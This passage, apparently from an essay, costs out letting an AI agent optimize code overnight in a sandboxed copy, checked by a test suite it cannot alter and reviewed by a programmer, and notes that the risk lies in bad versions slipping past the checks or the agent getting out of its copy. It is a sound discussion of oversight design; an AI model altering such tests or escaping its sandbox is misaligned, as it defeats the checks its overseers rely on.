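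The answer is different for an agent that spends the night trying to make a program run faster. It works on a copy of the code, with a fixed computing budget and no access to the internet or live data. In the morning, a test suite that the agent can't alter checks the new version and measures its speed, and a programmer reads the result. A failed night costs £40 of computing and £10 of the programmer's time, while a success saves the company £1,000.

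If only 30 per cent of nights succeed, the company still gains £250 a night on average. It can throw away a bad copy whether the agent went wrong at the tenth step or the thousandth, so the risk lies in bad versions that get through the morning's checks. If each of those costs £5,000 to repair, the company breaks even when the checks miss about 7 per cent of bad versions. With better checks, it could let the agent run all weekend, provided that the extra computing improved the chance of success enough to pay for itself and the agent could not get out of its copy.
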